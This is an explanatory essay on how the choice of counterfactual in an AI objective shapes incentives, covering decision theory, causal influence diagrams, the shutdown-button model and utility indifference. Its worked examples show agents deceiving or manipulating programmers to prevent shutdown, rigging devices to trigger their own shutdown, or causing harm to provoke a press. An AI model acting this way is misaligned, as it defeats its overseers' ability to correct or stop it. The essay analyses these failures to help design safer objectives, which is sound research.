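# Which counterfactual an AI objective uses, and how the choice changes the system's incentives

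## Three ways to suppose that something happens

A counterfactual is a supposition about how things would stand if some fact were different. Designers of AI systems sometimes write one into a system's objective, the quantity it tries to maximise. An objective might give a system the reward it would have received if nobody had pressed its shutdown button, or penalise it for every difference between the actual world and the world in which it had done nothing. Designers usually do this for safety, hoping to remove a motive to resist shutdown or to cause widespread disruption in pursuit of a goal. But "if nobody had pressed the button" has more than one mathematical reading, and systems that maximise different readings can behave quite differently.

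Conditioning treats the supposition as news. Intervention treats it as a change that someone makes from outside. A logical counterfactual treats it as a change in a computation's output everywhere that computation runs. All three come from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, where they are easiest to learn.

Most decision theory starts from expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. A bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing is worth 3. What this recipe leaves open is which probability to use, since the agent needs the chance of each outcome supposing that it takes the action. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the general formula with a slot for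 this, roughly:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) · U(o)

where a is an action and the sum runs over the outcomes o. Rival decision theories agree on everything here except the word "supposing". Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, has a quick example of how much hangs on it. If I learn that I own a Rolex, that is good evidence that I'm rich. If I bring it about that I own a Rolex, I'm poorer than I was.

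### Conditioning

An agent conditions on X by updating as if it had just learned X. It discards the possible situations where X is false and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. This gives P(B | X) = P(B and X) / P(X) and an expected utility of E[U | X]. Evidential decision theory recommends the action a with the highest E[U | a], which is the action the agent would most prefer to learn it had taken.

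E[U | X] is the average of U over the situations where X is true. It doesn't measure what X would change, so strictly speaking it isn't a counterfactual, but people use it as one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) lists it as a simple method of counterfactual reasoning and describes its problems. One is that the formula is undefined when P(X) is zero, so an agent that is certain it won't do something cannot evaluate doing it. A worse problem is that the conditional probabilities include every correlation between an action and its possible causes, relevant or not.

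Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent that must take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray flips its choice, and then it has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. Then in nearly all the cases where it takes the $100, a cosmic ray has hit it, so conditioning on taking the $100 gives an expected value of about −$900. The agent therefore takes the $1, which keeps its belief true.

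### Intervention

Working out the effects of an intervention requires knowing what causes what, as well as the probabilities. A structural causal model represents these causal relationships with one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes and a random disturbance, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

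The standard illustration, which Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, use, is a pavement and a sprinkler. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The intervention do(sprinkler = on) deletes the sprinkler's equation and puts a constant in its place:

```
Before                                After do(sprinkler = on)

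season    := u1                       season    := u1
rain      := f2(season, u2)           rain      := f2(season, u2)
sprinkler := f3(season, u3)           sprinkler := on
wet       := f4(rain, sprinkler, u4)  wet       := f4(rain, on, u4)
slippery  := f5(wet, u5)              slippery  := f5(wet, u5)

season -> rain -> wet -> slippery     season -> rain -> wet -> slippery
season -> sprinkler -> wet                      sprinkler -> wet
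```

On the graph, the operation removes only the arrow from season to sprinkler. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) states the general rule that surgery deletes only the arrows that enter the variables one sets.

For example, suppose half the days fall in a dry season and half in a wet one. In the dry season, the sprinkler runs on 80% of days and it rains on 10%. In the wet season, the sprinkler runs on 20% of days and it rains on 60%. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should infer that the season is probably dry and put the chance of rain at 20%. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, so the chance of rain stays at its overall 35%. Under causal decision theory, an agent treats its own actions like turning the sprinkler on, and chooses the action a with the highest E[U | do(a)].

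### Logical counterfactuals

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Both show 7336. If the sum were different, both displays would change, even though no signal passes between them. The calculators may also both happen to be pink, but painting one green wouldn't change the colour of the other.

Functional decision theory applies this to choice. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and supposes that the function has a different output. Anything else that runs the function, or predicts it accurately, then changes too, while anything only statistically associated with the decision stays the same. The agent maximises E[U | do(F = a)], where F is the function's output, not the physical act. This is the same graph surgery as before, on a different variable. The supposition is strange because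 a function's output is logically necessary. Nobody has yet found a general way to work out what would follow from it, so people draw the graph by hand.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains the contrast in terms of source code. When an agent plays against an opponent with identical code, "suppose my policy were different" could mean that only the agent's copy of the code had compiled differently, so the opponent's policy stays the same. It could also mean that the code compiles differently in every case, so the opponent's policy changes too. Humans seldom meet exact duplicates of themselves, but AI systems have code and weights that others can copy or inspect, so the question is much less unusual for them.

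### The inspection example

An agent can request an inspection of itself, which lowers its utility by 1. Before it chooses, its developers decide whether to grant it extra trust, which would raise its utility by 10. The agent doesn't know their decision, but it knows that across many such agents, 90% of those that requested an inspection had the grant, compared with 10% of those that didn't. This correlation could arise in two ways.

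In case A, the developers ran a copy of the agent on the same question. They granted trust if the copy requested the inspection and refused trust if the copy skipped the inspection, except that a clerical error reversed one decision in ten.

In case B, there is no copy. Half of all agents have a feature in their training that inclines them to request inspections, and the other half are inclined to skip them. Agents follow their inclination nine times in ten. The developers grant trust to exactly those agents whose training had the feature.

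```
Case A                                 Case B

F       := the program's output        T       := training feature (yes/no)
copy    := F                           F       := T, reversed 1 time in 10
request := F                           request := F
grant   := copy, reversed 1 in 10      grant   := T

U := 10 × grant − request              U := 10 × grant − request
```

Conditioning gives the same answer in both cases. Requesting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and skipping is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the agent requests.

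Intervention also gives the same answer in both, but the opposite one. It cuts the arrow into "request", and no arrow leads from "request" to "grant", so requesting doesn't change the probability p that the agent assigns to already having the grant. Requesting is worth 10p − 1 and skipping is worth 10p, so skipping is better by 1 for every value of p. If p is one half, for example, requesting is worth 4 and skipping is worth 5.

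The logical counterfactual gives different results in the two cases. In case A, setting F to "request" changes the copy's output along with the agent's, so the chance of a grant becomes 0.9 and the comparison is 8 against 1. In case B, F does not affect the training feature, which came earlier and computes nothing about the agent's choice, so the comparison is 4 against 5.

| Request against skip | Case A: a copy | Case B: a training feature |
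|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 8 against 1, request | 8 against 1, request |
| Intervention | 4 against 5, skip | 4 against 5, skip |
| Logical counterfactual | 8 against 1, request | 4 against 5, skip |

Neither conditioning nor intervention distinguishes the two cases. Conditioning uses only the joint probabilities of choice and grant, which are identical in both. Intervention uses only the effects of the physical act, and in both cases the only effect is a bill for 1.

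### Newcomb's problem and the evidential reply

Case A is a small version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A person faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box with either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take that box alone. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 under conditioning and taking both is worth $11,000. Under intervention the contents don't depend on the choice, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Under the logical counterfactual, taking one box is better. The conflict appears even with a weak predictor. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* has a version with a sure prize of $10,000 and a predictor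 that is right 51% of the time, where leaving the sure prize is still worth more under conditioning, by $510,000 to $500,000.

Philosophers have not reached a consensus in 57 years, by the count in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), which defends causal reasoning throughout. Neal argues that only a simulation of the person's thoughts could make predictions nearly perfect, and that someone in that situation couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Causal reasoning then favours taking one box, because the simulation's choice causes the money to be there. It likewise favours requesting for an agent in case A that gives even odds to being the copy and cares about what the original receives. If the agent is the copy, requesting raises the chance of a grant by 0.8, which is worth 8. If it is the original, requesting loses 1, so the average gain is 3.5.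 The table's "skip" under intervention in case A therefore assumes that the agent knows it is not the copy.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that people call one theory better than another without saying better at what, and I think most readers would agree. He proposes measuring a theory by how much a population would earn if a policy-maker made everyone in it follow that theory. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns more if switching theories would shift the probability of the prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For the inspection, that ratio is 1/10. Moving everyone from skipping to requesting raises the chance of a grant by 0.8 in case A and by nothing in case B, so this measure agrees with the logical counterfactual in both cases. A causal decision theorist can reply that an agent facing a finished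 decision isn't a policy-maker, and I don't think the measure by itself answers this.

Case B also has a classic counterpart, the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Conditioning seems to favor not smoking, just as it favors requesting in case B. Defenders of evidential decision theory have a reply that goes back to the philosopher Ellery Eells. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) presents it, the common cause can affect the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, so knowing these "screens off" the correlation, and the act itself gives the agent no further evidence. In case B, suppose the agent notices that it inclines towards requesting, and so knows that it has the feature. The grant is then certain, and conditioning on that too makes requesting worth 9 and skipping 10. If the agent notices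 the opposite inclination, requesting is worth −1 and skipping 0. The agent skips either way, so conditioning now agrees with intervention.

Gallow gives three reasons why the reply won't always work. An agent may lack access to its own beliefs and desires, or it may know them but not know how they produce its choice. Evidential decision theory is also supposed to judge the choices of agents that never reflected. Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory but concede that the lesion problem is an unfair test of it. If every agent in the population chose by conditioning, none would smoke, and smoking would correlate with nothing. The 90% in case B must likewise come from agents that don't choose by conditioning.

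They think a different case is the real problem for conditioning. An honest predictor learns whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. It sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is clean and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof of a clean house, so an agent that conditions on its action pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. The correlation comes from the rule for sending the letter, so self-knowledge doesn't remove it.

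### Decision rule and objective

So far, the suppositions have been about the agent's own options, and they belong to its decision rule, which is how it evaluates what it might do. In the shutdown and do-nothing examples at the start, the counterfactual is part of the objective that the agent is trying to maximise. A designer can choose one kind of counterfactual for the objective while the agent uses another in its decision rule.

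Both appear in a single expression in Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper on agents that accept shutdown. Their objective compensates the agent, when someone presses the button, with an amount that includes

E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

where U_N is the utility function for normal operation and a₁ is the agent's first action. The vertical bar conditions on the button staying unpressed, and it belongs to the objective. The semicolon marks the action under evaluation, and it belongs to the decision rule. One could compute the effects of a₁ by intervention and leave the bar as it is, which is why even an agent that chooses causally can end up managing the news, that is, acting to make good news more likely without making the world better.

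A counterfactual in the objective can also refer to a whole course of behaviour. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to people who wear them, so it gives everyone a wristband. In one of the paper's repairs, the reward for a drink depends on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. Nothing the robot does at the door can change that, so it no longer has a reason to hand out extra wristbands. It still ranks its actions by expected reward.

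The two choices interact in the inspection example. Suppose that in case B, where the agent doesn't know its inclination, it can also close the inspection office. If it does, its reward under the objective no longer depends on what actually happens. Instead, it gets the reward it would have received had it requested an inspection. The developers fix this reward in advance, and it is 8 if they compute it by conditioning and 4 if they compute it by intervention.

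| | Payment by conditioning (8) | Payment by intervention (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision rule (request 4, skip 5) | closes the office | skips |
| Evidential decision rule (request 8, skip 1) | indifferent between requesting and closing | requests |

The causal agent closes the office only because the payment depends on a correlation that its decision rule excludes. Calculating the payment by intervention instead removes that motive without changing the agent's decision rule.

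## How to find the counterfactual in an objective and test what it changes

In the inspection example, the developers chose between two explicit ways of calculating the payment. Most proposals begin as a sentence, such as "pay the machine what it would have earned today if nobody had pressed its stop button". You can find the counterfactual in a sentence like this by writing it as a formula, drawing a diagram of what causes what, and asking five questions. Which variable does the supposition change? Which kind of counterfactual does it use to make the change? From what time does the change apply? Whose model is the change made in? What stays fixed?

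### Five questions about one sentence

Suppose a factory machine develops a fault on one day in ten. A day's work is worth 10 if the machine is healthy and 2 if it is faulty. The programmers press the stop button on exactly the faulty days and repair the machine overnight. Today is Friday, and they have just pressed it. What the machine would have earned has at least three values:

```
E[earnings | not pressed]                    = 10
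E[earnings | do(not pressed)]                = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2
E[earnings under do(not pressed) | pressed]  = 2
```

All three formulas change the same variable, the button. The first conditions on nobody pressing it, which happens only on days without a fault. The second intervenes on the button and averages over all days, including those with a fault. The third also intervenes, but it keeps the fact that the programmers pressed the button today, which means the machine has a fault. The first two differ in the kind of counterfactual they use, and the last two differ in which facts they hold fixed. The choice affects behaviour because a machine that gets 10 whenever the programmers stop it has no reason to avoid faults, while one that gets 2 does.

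The counterfactual's starting time matters too. If nobody had pressed the button since Monday, any fault from earlier in the week would still be there. The chance that the machine has no fault on Friday would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and Friday's expected earnings would be about 6.7 instead of 9.2.

All these numbers come from a model, either the machine's own or one the developers fixed in advance. The third formula is especially sensitive to this choice. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains that two causal models can agree about the results of every experiment and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Experiments alone can't determine which model is right, so the developers have to add assumptions.

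### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks some nodes as the agent's decisions and some as its utility. The other nodes represent the rest of the world. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a version in which an arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding. Every node except the decisions has an equation. A policy, which is a rule for turning observations into actions, supplies the missing equations. The diagram then becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and one can intervene on it as before.

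Their main safety example is a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks:

```
original opinions -> influenced opinions -> clicks (utility)
posts (decision)  -> influenced opinions
posts (decision)  -> clicks
```

The designers want the system to show people posts that suit their interests. They don't want it to change people's opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict, for instance by making them more emotional.

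### Control incentives

An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if it could gain utility by influencing X. To make this precise, let d be some alternative decision and let X_d be the value that X would have had under d. Then U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if it kept to its policy but X took the value X_d. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some d and some possible observations give

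E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

For the recommender, this means imagining that the system shows its best posts while people's opinions develop as they would have under different posts. If the expected number of clicks changes, the best posts owed part of their value to their effect on opinions.

Under an older definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an agent has an incentive over X whenever it would benefit from setting X directly. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objects that a chess program would then always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. The newer definition counts only what the agent's decision can affect.

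One can often rule out a control incentive from the diagram, without any numbers. For a single decision, a diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. In the recommender's diagram, influenced opinions and clicks are on such a path, but original opinions are not.

The proof has two cases. If there is no such path, then either the decision doesn't affect X, so X_d is the same as X, or X doesn't affect utility, so changing it makes no difference. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal. If there is a path, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but it would get 0 if X took the value it would have had under decision 0.

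A missing path rules out the incentive in every model with that diagram, but the presence of a path shows only that some model with that diagram has the incentive. It isn't known how often models with such a path have the incentive, and the criterion doesn't measure how strong it is.

Conclusions drawn from a missing path are also only as reliable as the diagram. In Carey's example, the decision D is 0 or 1 and a variable W copies it. One model has U = W + D, and the other has U = 2D, with no arrow from W to U. The two models give identical results under every policy, but only the first has a control incentive over W. Someone who watched the agent act without intervening on W couldn't tell which diagram was right.

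Even with a correct diagram, the agent may affect X as a side effect. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive over X means little in practice if the agent has an incentive over a proxy for X, which can lead to the same decisions. The result can also depend on what counts as the agent. Carey describes a program that learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. There is a control incentive over the next state of the world if the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, but not if the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, even though the program behaves the same way in both cases.

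### The shutdown button model

Soares and colleagues study shutdown in a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent sees which and takes a second action, which may be to shut down. U_N is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. U_S rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two into a single utility function U that meets five requirements:

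1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The obvious first attempt is to switch between the two functions:

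```
U := U_N   if nobody presses the button
U := U_S   if someone presses it
```

This naive mixed objective meets the first requirement. An agent that maximised U_S alone would behave the same whether shutting down was worth 4 or 4,000, as long as it was worth more than carrying on. Once U combines U_S with U_N, the size of that value can change the agent's behaviour, because the agent can influence which of the two applies.

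Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4, and the chance that someone presses the shutdown button is 0.5. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. It could give up 1 unit of utility to cut the chance of a press to 0.1, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. The loss counts only in U_N, so the agent bears it only if nobody presses the button. Interfering raises its expected utility to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so the agent interferes, and the objective fails the second requirement.

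Making shutdown more valuable can reverse the problem by giving the agent a reason to cause a press. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15. Giving up 1 to raise the chance of a press to 0.9 is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the objective fails the third requirement. This could be dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

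Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. Their first theorem says that whenever the agent can pay to make a press less likely, it will do so if the value of shutdown is below some threshold. They give the threshold as

v − χ · p / δ

where v is the value of normal operation after paying, χ is the cost, p is the chance of no press if the agent leaves the button alone, and δ is how much paying raises that chance. Here it is 9 − 1 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 7.75. The second theorem is the mirror image, and the same calculation puts its threshold at 10.25.

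With shutdown worth between 7.75 and 10.25, neither manipulation is worthwhile. If manipulation lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as that loss approaches zero, 10 becomes the only safe value. Soares and colleagues therefore set the value of shutdown equal to the most that the agent could get from normal operation. They also note that not every action of this form is manipulative. An agent might spend extra effort making sure that a subagent obeys shutdown commands, which could reassure the programmers and so make them less likely to press the button.

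The model also shows why a path in the diagram doesn't prove an incentive. If the second action is fixed so that the agent shuts down exactly when someone presses the button, a path runs from the first action through the button to utility. With shutdown worth 4, the agent's best action is to pay, which gives 8.5. If it paid but the button behaved as though the agent hadn't paid, it would get 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, so it has a control incentive over the button. With shutdown worth 10, the path is still there, but the agent leaves the button alone and gets 10 whether or not anyone presses it, so it has no control incentive.

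### The attribution test

To test whether the choice of counterfactual is responsible for an objective's bad behaviour, one can change only the kind of counterfactual, keeping the world, the utilities and the available actions fixed, and recompute the best action. If the bad behaviour disappears, the choice caused it; otherwise, something else did.

The naive mixed objective contains no counterfactual, because U_N and U_S both apply to what actually happens. The only supposition left to change is in the decision rule, where the agent supposes that it takes a given first action. In the inspection example, conditioning and intervention could differ because the training feature influenced both the request and the grant. Nothing in this model influences both the action and the button, so the two can't differ here.

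Suppose the agent pays to prevent a press with some probability q, chosen independently of everything else. The probability that it pays and someone presses the button is then 0.1q. Conditioning on paying gives 0.1q / q = 0.1, which is also the chance of a press if one intervenes to make the agent pay. The comparison is therefore 7 against 8.5 whether one conditions or intervenes, or 15 against 18.9 if shutdown is worth 20. A logical counterfactual gives the same numbers, since nobody in the model copies or predicts the agent, so the bad behaviour remains whichever counterfactual the objective uses.

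The motive to manipulate comes from the gap between the value of shutdown and the value of normal operation. Changing the value of shutdown to 10, with everything else the same, removes the motive both to cause shutdown and to prevent it. A penalty for tampering with the button works less well. With shutdown worth 4, the penalty would have to raise the total value lost by using this particular manipulation above about 2.67. The agent would still gain from any method that lost less value than that and that the penalty didn't cover. Soares and colleagues argue that such a penalty gives the agent a reason to search for these methods.

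The test gives the opposite result for the agent that closed the inspection office, because calculating its payment by intervention removed the motive to close it. An evidential decision rule would also have removed that motive, so the test should change one counterfactual at a time. Bad behaviour can come from a mismatch between the objective and the decision rule.

The test also covers only the actions someone thought to include. When shutdown is worth 9, an agent whose only manipulation lowers its utility by 1 behaves well under every kind of counterfactual. If the agent also has a manipulation that lowers its utility by only 0.1 and has the same effect on the button, preventing a press is worth 9.81, compared with 9.5 for leaving the button alone.

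Setting the value of shutdown to 10 makes the agent indifferent only while normal operation is also worth 10. Soares and colleagues point out that an indifferent agent that then wins the lottery has a new reason to prevent shutdown, and one whose prospects get worse may have a reason to cause it. To keep the agent indifferent, the value of shutdown would have to change with its prospects, which is the idea behind utility indifference. But once someone has pressed the button, the value of normal operation is a counterfactual, because it depends on what would have happened if no one had pressed it.

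## Shutdown indifference computed by conditioning

Utility indifference pays the agent for being shut down, so that it expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, proposed the idea, and Soares and colleagues write a version of it for their three-step model:

```
U := U_N             if nobody presses the button
U := U_S + f(a₁)     if someone presses it

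f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]
```

The first term of f is a bonus equal to what the agent would expect from normal operation, which removes the reason to prevent a press. The second term subtracts what the agent expects from shutdown, which removes the reason to cause one.

The counterfactual is in the bonus, which is computed by conditioning the agent's own model of the world on a different state of the button. This holds only the agent's first action fixed, so nothing else that has happened by the time someone presses the button affects the size of the bonus.

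### Why the agent acts as if no press will come

The function f is well defined even though it depends indirectly on itself. The expectations in f depend on the agent's second action, which depends on U, and U contains f. But f(a₁) is the same number for every second action, so it can't change which one is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks whatever maximises U_S, and one can work out that choice before knowing f. The same argument proves the paper's Theorem 3, which says that an agent that sees a press behaves like one that maximises U_S.

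For the first action, let p be the chance that nobody presses the button after a₁. Then

```
E[U; a₁] = p × E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]
           + (1 − p) × (E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁))

         = p × E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]
           + (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]

         = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]
```

Substituting the definition of f cancels the two U_S terms. The remaining expression is the same in both cases and contains neither the chance of a press nor the value of shutdown.

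In the earlier example, normal operation was worth 10, shutdown was worth 4, and the agent could give up 1 to cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. If it leaves the button alone, f is 6 and it gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If it gives up 1, f is 5 and it gets 9 either way, so it leaves the button alone. If shutdown is worth 20 instead, f becomes −10 when the agent leaves the button alone, and the agent still chooses between 10 and 9. In a model with more steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every possible history so far. The adjustment then changes with the agent's prospects, so an agent that wins the lottery has no new reason to avoid shutdown.

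Theorem 4 generalises this. Of two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher E[U_N | not pressed; a₁], so it won't accept any loss in U_N just to change the chance of a press. By Theorem 5, it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were sure nobody would press the button, and it keeps maximising U_N if nobody does. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes the agent as "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur".

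The objective therefore meets the requirement to shut down after a press and, on a natural reading, the requirement to maximise U_N otherwise. It also seems to meet the two requirements not to prevent or cause a press. It fails the requirement about subagents, for reasons that have little to do with conditioning.

The agent doesn't hold a false belief about the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and explain it with a bet. An agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet wouldn't change its reward. It acts as if heads were impossible while knowing that the coin is fair. They prove that a fixed reward for an event produces the same behaviour as disbelieving in the event, but only for events whose probability the agent can't influence. An agent can influence both a shutdown button and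 the circumstances in which someone presses it.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues give an example in which the agent observes a fair coin toss as well as the button. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

Suppose that shutting down is worth 4 and that the programmers press the button one time in ten, however the coin lands.

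| First action | Chance of heads | Chance of no press | Average U_N if no press | f(a₁) | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 0.5 | 0.45 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The coin is fair in both rows, but with the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the average over unpressed cases includes no tails. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives 4 + 6 = 10, the same as if the coin had landed heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the requirement not to cause a press. It would build the arm even if doing so lowered U_N by 4, since 6 is still more than 5.

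Theorem 4 rules out sacrificing E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] to change the chance of a press, but building the arm raises that quantity, so the theorem implies that the agent builds it. The agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, but it still has a preference about when they press it.

Carey and Everitt write that indifference methods remove the agent's control incentive over the shutdown instruction. For this formula, that is true when presses are independent of everything else that affects U_N, but not in the coin example. If the agent built the arm but the button behaved as though the agent had only watched, the agent would get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5 instead of 10, so it has a control incentive by the definition given earlier.

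The problem arises because the bonus on a tails day comes from an average over heads days. For an agent that switches from one reward function to another at a set time, Armstrong and O'Rourke instead calculate the compensation from the actual history up to the switch. If the same rule were applied to the coin, the bonus after tails would be 0, because normal operation would have earned nothing from that point. Building the arm would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

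### Manipulating the operators

In the reverse of the coin example, an arm already exists that presses the button if the coin lands heads. If the agent leaves the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on tails, so the agent's expected utility is 0. Removing the arm raises this to 5, so the agent removes it, which violates the requirement not to prevent a press.

People can have the same effect as the arm. Because U_N may contain mistakes, the programmers may want to stop an outcome that scores well on it. For example, suppose U_N rewards a factory's output but leaves out safety, and output is highest when the machines run without their guards. High and normal output are equally likely, and are worth 10 and 0 respectively. The programmers press the button nine times in ten when they see high output and one time in ten when they see normal output. Only a tenth of the days without a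 press then have high output, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

If the agent could persuade the programmers to do the reverse, pressing mostly on normal days, its expected utility would be 9. The overall chance of a press would still be one half, so the frequency of shutdowns wouldn't reveal the change. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent in this position would have an incentive to modify its programmers. They add that an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that the programmers press the button.

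Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference leads to safe shutdown under certain assumptions. The main one is that an agent maximising E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] leaves its operator "vigilant", meaning that the operator asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse. In the factory, the agent has a reason to undermine this vigilance.

In another example from their paper, an operator wants shutdown half the time, and the agent's normal reward favours manipulating the operator, who may then fail to ask for shutdown. The agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent shuts down. An objective that computes the button by intervention leads to the same policy, so under the attribution test the choice of counterfactual doesn't cause this behaviour.

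### The lottery ticket

The agent doubles its expected utility with a coin, and it can gain far more with a rarer piece of good news. Suppose an ordinary day is worth 10 and a lottery ticket costs 1. The ticket pays 1,000,000 with a probability of one in ten million, so it returns 0.1 on average. Buying it lowers the expected value of the day to 9.1, so an ordinary U_N-maximiser wouldn't buy one.

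The agent with the indifference objective can buy a ticket and also build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. The button now stays unpressed only if the agent has won, so

E[U_N | not pressed; ticket and device] = 10 − 1 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,009.

The agent buys the ticket and builds the device, even though it knows that it will almost certainly lose and shut down. The result doesn't depend on the odds of winning, so a ticket with a one-in-a-trillion chance would be just as attractive. Researchers have nicknamed this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, because the agent acts as if it could make any unlikely event happen by arranging to be shut down if the event doesn't happen.

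An imperfect device weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the device fails to press the button after one losing ticket in a thousand, nearly all cases without a press are device failures, and the chance of having won, given no press, is only about one in ten thousand. The plan is still worth 9 + 100 = 109, against 10 for an ordinary day. The agent also has a strong reason to make the device more reliable, which means working to ensure its own shutdown on nearly every day.

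Compensation isn't necessary for this to happen. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes an objective without any compensating term, which gives normal operation and shutdown fixed weights:

0.75 × E[U_N | not pressed, a] + 0.25 × E[U_S | pressed, a]

Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, which would be very bad according to U_N. The agent can take control of the button and commit to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if this had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. If it has a lottery ticket, it acts as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Both objectives include the expected value of U_N given no press. An agent can raise that value by choosing which outcomes lead to a press, without making any outcome better.

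### A causal agent that manages the news

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory. They quote the philosopher David Lewis's criticism, in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), that the evidential theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

The termite letter resembles this problem, but it exploits a fault in the agent's decision rule, and the fault here is elsewhere. *Exploiting EDT* (Benya Fallenstein, 2014) describes a version of the letter that exploits the same rule. A researcher e-mails an evidential agent to ask for $100 million, and the agent pays because paying is proof that no costly scandal is coming.

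Changing the decision rule is enough here, since an agent that chooses by intervention keeps its money. Abram Demski pointed out in a comment on the post that an evidential agent that knew of the scheme in advance would send the researcher's e-mails to its spam folder. The shutdown agent, by contrast, makes a special effort to build the arm.

Changing the decision rule does not change the shutdown agent's choice, because the agent already evaluates its actions causally. It correctly predicts that the arm, if built, will press the button on tails, and that the coin will land tails half the time. Nothing in the example predicts the agent or shares a cause with its choice, so conditioning on the action or using a logical counterfactual gives the same probabilities as a causal intervention. Under all three decision rules, building the arm is worth 10 and watching is worth 5.

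The error comes from conditioning on "not pressed" in E[U_N | not pressed; a₁], which discards the cases where someone presses the button. U gives 10 when the arm presses the button, so an agent that predicts perfectly and reasons causally will still build the arm. The designers have written evidential reasoning into the quantity the agent maximises, so an agent that reasons better will only find better ways to exploit it.

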